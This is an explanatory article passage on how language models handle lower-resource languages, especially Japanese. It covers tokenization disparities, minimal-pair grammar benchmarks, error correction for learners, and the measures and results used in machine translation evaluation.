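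In the earlier example, "dog" and 犬 both start as three tokens. If the first step joins "og", English needs two tokens and Japanese three, so the next step joins two bytes of 犬. After four steps each word is a single token, whereas ordinary BPE needed seven steps to make 犬 a single token. However, "fog" and "dot" stay split for longer. In Foroutan and colleagues' tests, token counts became more equal across languages with almost no loss of overall efficiency, but accuracy hardly changed.

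Byte-level models, such as Google's ByT5, read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary, so the way they split a language doesn't depend on how often it appeared in a tokenizer's sample. But every text becomes much longer, and scripts that need more bytes are still at a disadvantage. The sentence about the cat is 27 bytes in Japanese and 19 in English, which makes the Japanese version about 1.4 times as long. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that byte lengths differ more than fourfold between some pairs of languages.

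A provider could also charge less per token in languages that need more tokens, as *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?* recommends. This would require no change to the model, but it would not make answers faster or let the context window hold more text.

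## Grammar: judging and analysing sentences

The amount of text, transfer from other languages and tokenization all affect how well a model predicts a language. Grammar tests measure how much of the language's grammar it has learned, but the results depend on which ability is tested. A model may give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, yet answer wrongly when a user asks which of two sentences is correct. Analysing a sentence is a third ability, which involves dividing the sentence into words, naming their parts of speech and working out which words depend on which.

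### Testing preferences with minimal pairs

The usual test of preference uses minimal pairs, in which only one of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical. Researchers run both sentences through the model, without asking it a question, and multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher product. The table gives an example with invented probabilities, leaving out the first word and the full stop.

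| Sentence | cats | drink / drinks | milk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats drink milk. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.00006 |
| The cats drinks milk. | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000002 |

The model passes here, because the grammatical sentence is 30 times as probable. Guessing would score 50% on average. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a rare word such as an obscure town's name affects both about equally. The test also works on base models, because it involves no instructions.

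One weakness is that a tokenizer may split the two sentences into different numbers of tokens. Each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by another number below 1, so the sentence with more tokens tends to get a lower probability. Some researchers correct for length, as in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate during pretraining.

The best-known collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian version, lists similar collections in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian. Their makers chose different constructions and wrote the pairs in different ways. If a model scores 90% on the Dutch pairs and 80% on the Japanese ones, the Japanese pairs may simply be harder.

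### Agreement in 101 languages

MultiBLiMP uses one method in 101 languages, which makes scores easier to compare. It takes real sentences from databases of annotated text and changes the ending of one word, so that a verb or participle no longer agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. It contains 121,305 pairs of original and altered sentences.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Zhanyu Chen and Jaap Jumelet used it to test six families of open models: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and TinyAya. They compared the base and post-trained versions of each model and sorted the languages into four tiers by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. The table shows scores averaged across the largest model in each family. The last two columns come from the unrounded scores.

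| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |

The base models' scores rise with the amount of training text, but by less with each tier. Moving up from the lowest tier adds 18 points. Moving up to the highest adds only 4, although the minimum amount of text for that tier is 100 times the minimum for the tier below. Agreement is common in ordinary text, so a model can probably learn most of it from a moderate amount.

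Accuracy in the lowest tier varies widely between languages, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for every base model. Some of these languages, such as Gothic and Hittite, are ancient, so the tier's average is a poor guide to how well models handle small languages that people speak today. TinyAya's developers emphasised languages with little text, but its base model still scored 62.1% in the lowest tier, against 97.6% in the highest.

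### What post-training does to grammar

Post-training lowered the average score in every tier by a similar number of percentage points, but the lowest tier lost a larger share of its margin above guessing. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, and the base models in the lowest tier scored only 15.3 points above that. Post-training lowered their score by 2.8 points, or about 18% of that margin, compared with about 7% in the highest tier.

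Chen and Jumelet made the same adjustment for individual languages. Gemma 3 27B lost 6% of its above-chance score in English and 19% in Hebrew. Larger models generally lost less, particularly in languages with plenty of text. Between the Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the loss fell from 23% to 7% in the highest tier and from 36% to 21% in the lowest.

Model family mattered more than size. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, lost 1.4% of its above-chance score on average, while the largest Gemma 4 model lost 30.9%. Developers post-train mostly on high-resource languages, which may explain why scores fall more in smaller languages. But none of these developers has published its post-training methods in enough detail to show why the families differ.

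Chen and Jumelet also tracked individual pairs in the largest Gemma 4. Post-training turned 14.5% of all pairs from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right. In most of the lost pairs, the base model had preferred the grammatical sentence by a small margin. But small margins cannot fully explain the difference between tiers. Among pairs with the same margin, the odds of losing one were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest, depending on the family.

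Even simple English sentences were affected. In one, the base model preferred the correct "Many details remain", but the post-trained model preferred "Many details remains", although there was no other noun between the subject and the verb to cause confusion.

Some of the apparent damage may come from the test. Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain sentences but gave post-trained models the same sentences in a chat format, where a sentence with no request attached is unusual. Gemma 4's results suggest that it kept more of its grammar than its probabilities indicate. Its score on probabilities fell from 85.6% to 76.1% after post-training, but when the researchers asked it which sentence was correct, it scored 82.3%, close to the base model's 84.4%.

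### Asking which sentence is correct

Chen and Jumelet used four methods. In one, they compared the probabilities of the bare sentences, as in the table above. In two others, they first gave the model a short sentence naming the language, either in English or in the language itself, such as *Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch* ("This is a sentence in German"). In the fourth, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with 1 or 2.

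| Method | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sentences | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| With an introduction in English | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| With an introduction in the language tested | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Asking for the correct sentence | 70.1% | 69.6% |

Asking the models to choose gave the lowest average and the largest differences between models. The post-trained Llama 3 8B preferred the grammatical sentence 79.2% of the time but picked it only 57.3% of the time when asked. A learner who asked that model to choose between two sentences would get an answer not much better than chance, even though the model would usually write the correct one. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the scores may underestimate how well a model answers when it reasons first.

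An introduction in the language tested made almost no difference for languages with plenty of text but helped more for those with little. Chen and Jumelet conclude that testing bare sentences underestimates models in lower-resource languages. That seems right, but having an introduction may matter more than its language. For post-trained models, the English introduction produced 1.8 of the 2.3 points gained. They also had no full translation for 13 of the 36 languages in the lowest tier, and used a substitute, such as a few words naming the language.

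Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is unreliable in English too. *統語論研究の例文に基づくLLMの英語文法性判断ベンチマーク構築* (吉村, 森部 and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 5,571 English example sentences from works on linguistics. The models had to label each sentence with the marks linguists use: "ok", "?", "??" or an asterisk for an ungrammatical sentence. GPT-4o accepted 75% of the grammatical sentences and rejected 65% of the ungrammatical ones. GPT-5 accepted 94% but rejected only 20%.

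GPT-5 was probably at least as good at English grammar as GPT-4o. The prompt did not explain the marks, and GPT-5 often chose "?", which the researchers counted as acceptable. So when a model does badly on such questions in a smaller language, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the grammar or has misunderstood the question.

### Languages that do better or worse than expected

A model may need more text to learn constructions that are rarer than agreement. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. English speakers can say "The cat doesn't drink milk anymore", but most would not say "The cat drinks milk anymore". It has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, but none in Japanese.

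The researchers compared twelve multilingual models with Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on one language. The larger Goldfish models learned from 1 gigabyte of text.

| Language | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Goldfish, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.1% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Turkish | 96.2% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
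| Slovak | 84.4% | 83.0% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Icelandic | 85.1% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Average of all languages tested | 94.6% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 94.8% |

In Slovak, a small model trained on 1 gigabyte of text beat a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by 12 points. The likely reason is that Slovak made up too little of the large model's training. A shortage of Slovak text or a special difficulty in the language is unlikely to be the cause, since the small model did better with 1 gigabyte.

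The differences between developers fit this explanation. Scores rose with the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl for Llama, Qwen and Aya, but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers put more emphasis on covering many languages. The amount of text on the web matters less when a developer makes good use of the text available.

A few of these figures are uncertain. Icelandic has only 47 pairs, so each one changes the score by about 2 percentage points. Speakers of 17 languages checked samples and said that a pair lacked the intended contrast in 9.6% of their judgements overall and 30% of those for English. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

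They also tested a much simpler program that counts sequences of up to five words, and it scored 63.2%. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs this program got right and 87.7% on the others, so familiar word combinations account for part of their success. For six models tested on the 28 languages that appear in both collections, scores on these pairs averaged 4.7 points lower than on MultiBLiMP. The gap was negligible for Gemma 3 27B but 11.3 points for OLMo-2 32B. Models that are weaker in a language seem to learn its common patterns long before its rare ones.

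A comprehension test gave a more surprising order. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave models and native speakers short descriptions, each followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, they asked whether Mary deceived Lucy after the description "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". Linguists adapted the 40 English items into 11 other languages, and 40 native speakers of each language took the test. The table shows estimated accuracy in seven of the languages.

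| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

All three models scored higher in Spanish than in English, although Grok-3's difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, even though Catalan has only a tiny fraction of the training text. Catalan may benefit from transfer from Spanish, since every model scored higher in languages more similar to Spanish.

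The models' Japanese scores were close to guessing, although Japanese speakers did slightly better than speakers of the other languages. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that a non-Latin script and limited data combined to cause this. Neither explanation fits well, because Japanese has far more web text than Catalan, and the same models did much better in Chinese and Russian, which also use non-Latin scripts. When the researchers looked for an effect of "language size", they measured it by the number of speakers, not the amount of text.

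The wording of the items may be part of the problem. A Japanese version of the example might contain ルーシーはメアリーにだまされた (*Rūshī wa Mearī ni damasareta*, "Lucy was deceived by Mary"). The particle *ni* marks Mary as the deceiver here, but with other verbs it can mark the person who receives something. All 40 items join clauses in a similar way, so a single recurring difficulty could lower the whole score. The models also had to answer in one word, so they could not first write out who did what. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models.

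### Grammar tests for Japanese

Agreement tests don't work in Japanese because its verbs don't change with the number, person or gender of the subject. "I drink", "the cat drinks" and "the cats drink" all use 飲む (*nomu*). MultiBLiMP therefore leaves out Japanese, even though Japanese has more text than nearly all the languages in the benchmark.

In 2023, Taiga Someya and Yohei Oseki built JBLiMP, a Japanese collection, from examples in linguistics papers. It has 331 pairs, compared with 67,000 in the English BLiMP, according to *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024). The pairs cover 39 patterns, with about eight pairs each. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which presents a Russian version of BLiMP, groups the Japanese pairs under 11 headings, including the particles a verb requires, words a speaker can leave out, and the placement of numbers.

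*Copy First, Translate Later* reports that the models tested by Someya and Oseki scored at least 85% on four of these headings, including the particles that verbs require, but as low as 17% on constructions that link distant parts of a sentence. Random guessing would score about 50%, so models that scored 17% must have consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentences, perhaps because those contained more common word sequences or fewer tokens.

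*JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) is a larger test in which models judge one sentence at a time. It contains 10,020 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. About 86% came from textbooks and handbooks, and the rest came from journal articles and involve subtler points. The researchers trained nine models on some of the textbook sentences and tested them on others. All nine were of an older type that classifies text instead of writing it.

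Accuracy is misleading here because most of the sentences are acceptable. The table therefore includes the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a model that labels every sentence the same way and 1 for one that labels them all correctly.

| | Textbooks: accuracy | Textbooks: correlation | Journals: accuracy | Journals: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Japanese model | 86.4% | 0.46 | 82.2% | 0.51 |
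| Best multilingual model | 83.1% | 0.21 | 77.2% | 0.32 |
| Individual Japanese speakers | 76.0% | 0.38 | 85.4% | 0.65 |
| Always "acceptable" | about 83% | 0 | about 73% | 0 |

The best Japanese model did better than individual speakers on the textbook sentences and worse on those from journals. But the journal comparison favours the speakers, because Someya and colleagues had removed 380 journal sentences on which most speakers disagreed with the linguists. They did not remove such sentences from the textbook set.

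The two models in the table have the same number of layers, but one was trained only on Japanese and the other on many languages. The Japanese model did clearly better. This fits the curse of multilinguality, though the models also differed in their tokenizers and training text.

*JCoLA* also tests honorifics, the nearest thing Japanese has to subject-verb agreement. The verb has to suit the subject's social standing, much as an English verb has to agree with its subject in number. In one pair of sentences, the verb takes the respectful form お褒めになった (*o-home ni natta*, "praised"). This is acceptable when Professor Ito praises Mary, but not when Mary praises Professor Ito, because the respectful form then honours Mary instead of the professor.

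The models did comparatively poorly on these sentences. Someya and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the subject and the verb, but in their example only two words, the object and its particle, come between them. Working out who deserves respect may be harder for the models. The category has only 105 sentences, too few to show which explanation is right. Newer chatbots have also been trained on far more Japanese text than any of these models.

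### How tokenization can reverse a preference

In Japanese, a speaker can say 私は寒い (*watashi wa samui*, "I am cold") but not normally 母は寒い (*haha wa samui*) to mean "My mother is cold", because only the mother can feel that directly. The speaker has to show that the statement is based on evidence, as in 母は寒そうだ (*haha wa samusō da*, "My mother looks cold"). The same rule applies to sadness, pain and other inner states, except in fiction, where a narrator can know what characters feel.

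Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this rule in *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The table gives the median perplexity of Llama 3 8B for sentences about the mother.

| Adjectives tested | Direct form (wrong) | Evidence form (right) | Form the model prefers |
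|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6,900 | 37,000 | Wrong |
| Only those that tokenize well | 3,900 | 1,300 | Right |

The adjectives that caused trouble end in *-shii*, such as 悲しい (*kanashii*, "sad"). Llama 3's tokenizer handles 寒そう ("looks cold") normally, but it has no suitable token for part of 悲しそう ("looks sad") and breaks that part into bytes. The model gives those bytes very low probabilities, which lowers the probability of the whole sentence. As a result, it rates the ungrammatical version, 母は悲しい, as more likely. With 寒い it tends to rate the grammatical version higher, so it seems to have learned something about the rule.

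Weblab-10B was the only model to prefer the right form in every comparison, despite having a worse tokenizer for Japanese. Its developers reused an English tokenizer, and 66% of its tokens on the test sentences were byte pieces, compared with 8% for Llama 3. The tokenizer splits nearly every Japanese sentence about equally finely, so neither form has much of an advantage. Uneven tokenization may therefore do more harm than fine splitting on this kind of test.

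Gambardella and colleagues assume that the model is more likely to write the form with the lower perplexity. This can be wrong when two sentences have different numbers of tokens, because perplexity averages over tokens. For example, a four-token sentence with a total probability of 1 in 100 million has a perplexity of 100. A six-token sentence with a total probability of 1 in a billion is ten times less likely, but its perplexity is about 32.

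Tokenization is also unlikely to be the whole cause. The researchers asked the post-trained Llama 3 to translate "My mother is cold" into Japanese 100 times, and it never produced a correct sentence, even though 寒い ("cold") tokenizes well. Weblab got all 100 right, but it got none right for "lonely" and only six for "pain". The English sentence may have led both models to translate word for word. GPT-4o, a much larger model, made the same kind of mistake in an example from the paper.

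### Analysing a sentence

In Japanese, analysis usually starts with finding the words, because there are no spaces between them. The table shows one possible analysis of the sentence about the cat, 猫が牛乳を飲んだ。

| Word | Part of speech | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 猫 (cat) | Noun | 飲んだ |
| が (*ga*) | Particle | 猫 |
| 牛乳 (milk) | Noun | 飲んだ |
| を (*o*) | Particle | 牛乳 |
| 飲んだ (drank) | Verb | Nothing |

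Some analysers would also separate the past-tense ending だ from the verb. Some word boundaries are harder to find. 外国人参政権 means "voting rights for foreigners" when divided as 外国人 + 参政権, but a program that divides it as 外国 + 人参 + 政権 gets "foreign carrot government".

Dedicated analysers such as MeCab look up the possible words in a dictionary and choose the most likely sequence. Several of the Japanese models tested in *JCoLA* were trained on text that MeCab or a similar program, Juman++, had already divided into words. Most large multilingual models don't use such a program, and their tokens can begin or end in the middle of a word.

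A general language model has to write its analysis as an answer. The *LLM-jp* project built a set of tests that includes finding dependencies, working out who did what to whom, and giving the pronunciation of kanji. The second task is difficult in Japanese because sentences often leave out the subject or object. The pronunciation test has no close English equivalent. For instance, 今日 is usually read *kyō* ("today") but can also be read *konnichi* ("nowadays").

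The dependency test compares the model's list of links with the correct list. Suppose the correct links are from "cat" to "drank" and from "milk" to "drank". A model that gives the first link but connects "milk" to "cat" gets one of the two links right and scores 50%. A model can also lose points if it analyses the sentence correctly but writes the links in the wrong format, which would not happen with a program built for the task.

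Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3*, a public ranking of models in Japanese, runs these tests on many language models. It combines the dependency and pronunciation tests with JBLiMP and *JCoLA* into a single "syntactic analysis" score, so a model can rank well by judging sentences without being good at parsing them. The ranking includes only language models, so it also doesn't show whether the best of them are now as good as MeCab at dividing and tagging text. For large collections of text, a dedicated analyser needs far less computation.

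### Finding and correcting learners' mistakes

Teachers and learners are more likely to want corrections than sentence diagrams. *DICO-JALF v.1.0* (Prihantoro, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well ChatGPT 4.0 could mark errors in essays by Indonesian students of Japanese. The students wrote about their hobbies in June and July 2024, and Japanese teachers reviewed ChatGPT's work on 107 of the essays. The researchers used MeCab to tag parts of speech and ChatGPT only to mark errors.

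They report an average accuracy of 70.3% across four different scores, which is not the share of errors that ChatGPT found.

| What the teachers checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passages that ChatGPT treated as correct | 84.8% |
| Passages that ChatGPT marked as wrong | 60.4% |
| The type of error, such as a wrong particle | 65.7% |
| The cause of the error, such as a wrong form | 70.3% |

About 40% of the passages that ChatGPT marked as wrong were correct. For example, it marked できます (*dekimasu*, "can") as wrong in a correct sentence about drawing. When it labelled a mistake as a particle error, it was right 77% of the time, but when it labelled one as a wrong choice of verb, it was right only 33% of the time.

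Prihantoro and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did worse in Japanese than in an English study, where accuracy exceeded 90%, because it was trained on less Japanese text than English. The English study tested how well it labelled speech acts, such as apologies, so the comparison provides little evidence about its handling of Japanese grammar.

In *大規模言語モデルによる日本語文法誤り訂正の性能評価*, 花房, 宮田 and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on correcting Japanese grammar. They trained all of the models except OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on examples of corrections. The table gives the percentage of errors in learners' sentences that each of four models corrected. Swallow is a version of Llama with further training on Japanese.

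| Type of error | Llama 8B | Swallow 8B | Qwen 14B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 52.1% | 61.0% | 56.5% | 77.2% |
| Verb endings | 40.3% | 60.3% | 49.2% | 67.1% |
| Choice of auxiliary verb | 43.5% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 54.4% |
| Spelling | 53.0% | 57.0% | 51.7% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.2 corrected the most errors of every type without special training for the task. Among the smaller models, those with more Japanese in their training generally did better. Swallow did better than Llama on all four error types in the table, with a 20-point lead on verb endings. The two models have the same number of parameters, so Swallow's extra Japanese training text is the most likely reason.

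GPT-5.2 scored 0.32 out of 1 on the same sentences under a measure that also penalises unnecessary changes, and the best Swallow model scored 0.33. Many models rewrote sentences that were already correct. Given 助言を受けたいです (*jogen o uketai desu*, "I would like to receive advice"), GPT-5.2 and several others replaced the verb with いただきたい (*itadakitai*), a humble form that shows respect to the person giving the advice. The result is good Japanese, but a learner might conclude that the original was a mistake. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters changed the sentence to 助言をしたいです, "I would like to give advice".

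## Translation

To translate, a model has to understand a text in one language and write it in another. Understanding a language usually takes less training text than writing it, so models generally translate out of a lower-resource language better than into it.

### How a general model learns to translate

A dedicated translation system learns from parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 as part of No Language Left Behind, covers about 200 languages. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses these to write the translation token by token, in the language set by a tag. To get enough sentence pairs, Meta searched the web for sentences with matching meanings and also used back-translation. In back-translation, a model translates real text in, say, Hausa into English, and the new system then learns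 to turn that English into the original Hausa. The system therefore learns to produce Hausa from real examples, even if the English is clumsy.

A general language model learns mostly from documents that are each in one language. Because 猫 and "cat" appear in similar contexts, the model can represent them similarly. Its training text also contains translations that nobody collected for the purpose, such as those in bilingual web pages and phrasebooks. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translation pairs in the training text of Google's PaLM model, in at least 44 languages. In small experiments, these pairs had a substantial effect on translation, though less in larger models. Languages with little ordinary text also had few pairs.

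General models can follow instructions about style and use a whole document as context, while NLLB-200 translates one sentence at a time. But NLLB-200 can do better in languages that are rare in a general model's training text. *TopXGen* (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared a version of NLLB-200 with Gemma 3 27B on translation from English into ten lower-resource languages. The table shows results for six of them on two automatic measures of quality. BLEU counts words shared with a human translation, and MetricX is a neural network that predicts how many errors a person would find.

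| Target language | BLEU, NLLB-200 | BLEU, Gemma 3 | MetricX, NLLB-200 | MetricX, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 36.2 | 35.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Nepali | 26.6 | 25.7 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Basque | 25.0 | 27.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Hausa | 28.8 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 23.4 | 12.6 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Xhosa | 23.2 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Higher BLEU scores and lower MetricX scores are better. NLLB-200 scored better than Gemma on BLEU in nine of the ten languages, but on MetricX in only five. It scored better on both measures in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Somali and Xhosa, even though it had about an eighth as many parameters.

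### Measuring the quality of a translation

BLEU compares a translation with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the fraction of the translation's *n*-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "The cat drank milk" and a system writes "The cat drank some milk". Four of the system's five words appear in the reference, as do two of its four word pairs and one of its three triples, but neither of its two four-word sequences does. Because *p*<sub>4</sub> is zero, the score is zero even though the translation is nearly perfect. Researchers therefore count matches over a whole test set, and usually multiply the score by 100.

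BLEU also treats a word with one wrong ending as a complete miss, which is harsh on languages with long words. It needs a program to find the words in Japanese. The measure chrF avoids both problems by comparing sequences of one to six characters:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

*P* is the share of the translation's sequences that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation. Suppose the Turkish reference is *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") and the system writes *evlerimde* ("in my houses"). No whole word matches, but 7 of the translation's 8 two-character sequences are among the reference's 10. For sequences of that length, *P* is 0.875, *R* is 0.7 and the score is 0.73, which is high for a translation with the wrong meaning. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

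Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX can give credit for a good paraphrase. Researchers build them by training a multilingual language model on human ratings to predict how a person would score a translation. This depends on having a model that understands both languages and ratings to train it on, and a lower-resource language may have neither. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used only chrF++ to pre-rank systems in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and Maasai, from Kenya and Tanzania. Nobody had established that the learned metrics worked in these two languages, and the metrics agreed with each other less there than in most other languages.

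Many learned metrics also have no information about the intended language of a translation. *In the Blind* (2026) describes an attempt to pick the best of several systems' translations by combining automatic rankings. A language identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language. Most of these were meant to be in low-resource languages but were in a better-resourced language of the same region or script.

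Developers now often ask a large language model to judge translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, compares several measures with human ratings from the 2026 edition of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. A perfect score is 1 in both columns.

| Measure | Agreement on individual translations | Agreement on the ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
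| COMET | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET, a larger learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |

Counting characters was about as reliable as COMET on individual translations and more reliable for ranking systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, also reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well. One likely reason is that developers train their systems to score well on these metrics. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, trained partly on xCOMET's scores, came first in the WMT25 automatic ranking for English into Japanese, but human raters gave it 79.9, below at least seven other entries.

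Measures that reward similarity to a human reference can also penalise a system for translating better than the reference. *REBEAL* (2026) checked how references ranked when WMT's raters scored them alongside machine translations. A reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

Researchers still judge other measures against human ratings. For most languages in WMT25, raters marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, the score was calculated from the errors using a formula. People disagree a lot about such scores. In Tencent's test, ten professional annotators scored the same Chinese–English translations, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Averages over hundreds of passages vary much less.

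### How quality varies with the amount of text

WMT25 chose difficult texts on purpose, including opinion articles, social media threads and automatic transcripts of speech. The table gives human raters' scores for translations from English. "Human" means a professional translation, which they scored in the same way.

| Target language | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
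| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Not rated | 7.7 |

Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing scores between languages, because the raters and systems differ. Comparing each model with the human translation for the same language is safer. Claude 4 scored 5 points above the human translation in Chinese, 10 below it in Japanese and 40 below it in Icelandic. The models also differ more from each other in the smaller languages. For example, three developers may all have enough Chinese text, while only one has made good use of the available Icelandic text.

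Bhojpuri is an exception to this pattern, since Gemini's translations scored higher than the human ones. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so transfer from Hindi probably helps.

The Maasai scores are hard to interpret because even the human translation scored below 10. Kocmi and colleagues describe the translations as largely unusable and report that systems often wrote Swahili instead. But raters marked an average of 1.4 errors per passage in Maasai and 4.9 in Icelandic, even though Maasai received far lower scores. The Maasai raters also agreed with each other less than the raters of any other language for which agreement was reported. The test therefore gives little idea of how good the best Maasai translation was.

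Models have improved since then. Tencent tested newer ones on FLORES-200, a set of sentences from web articles with translations in about 200 languages. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over translation to and from English. AI models scored the translations. Judge A is the average of a DeepSeek and a Qwen model, and judge B is an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | 33 main languages, judge A | 64 lower-resource languages, judge A | 33 main languages, judge B | 64 lower-resource languages, judge B |
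|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.9 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 87.8 | 64.1 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| Hy-MT2 7B | 90.0 | 38.8 | 89.4 | 44.1 |
| Hy-MT3 7B | 93.6 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 85.4 |

For the three largest commercial models, the difference between the groups of languages is at most 4 points. For Gemma 4 E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, it is more than 20 points. The models in the last two rows are the same size, but Tencent's developers built Hy-MT2 for 38 languages and Hy-MT3 for 102. Hy-MT3's score in lower-resource languages is more than double Hy-MT2's, so a small model may do badly in a language only because its developers didn't train it for that language.

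These scores probably understate the remaining gap. The average includes translation into English, which is the easier direction. FLORES-200 has been public since 2022, so some models may have trained on it. The judges may also miss errors in languages they handle poorly. When Tencent tested translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur and other languages of China, judge A gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1 and judge B gave it 71.8.

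Harder texts, such as those from WMT26, leave more room for improvement. Judge A gave the three commercial models between 87 and 90 points on them. Even this comparison left out Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the smallest languages in the competition.

### Into and out of a lower-resource language

The Icelandic for "The cat drank the milk" is *Kötturinn drakk mjólkina*. A model can translate this into English even if the only Icelandic it has learned is that *kött-* means "cat", *drakk* means "drank" and *mjólk* means "milk". It can ignore the endings because only the cat could be drinking, and it was trained on enough English to write the sentence fluently.

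To write the Icelandic sentence, the model has to get those endings right. "The cat" is *kötturinn* as the subject, *köttinn* as the object and *kettinum* after some prepositions. "The milk" is *mjólkin* as the subject but has to be *mjólkina* here. English doesn't have these endings, so the model can learn them only from Icelandic text or, to some extent, from related languages.

Writing is also harder because a reader can often guess a rare word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, but a writer has to produce the word. This fits the finding by Alastruey and colleagues that many models can interpret a poorly supported language without being able to write it.

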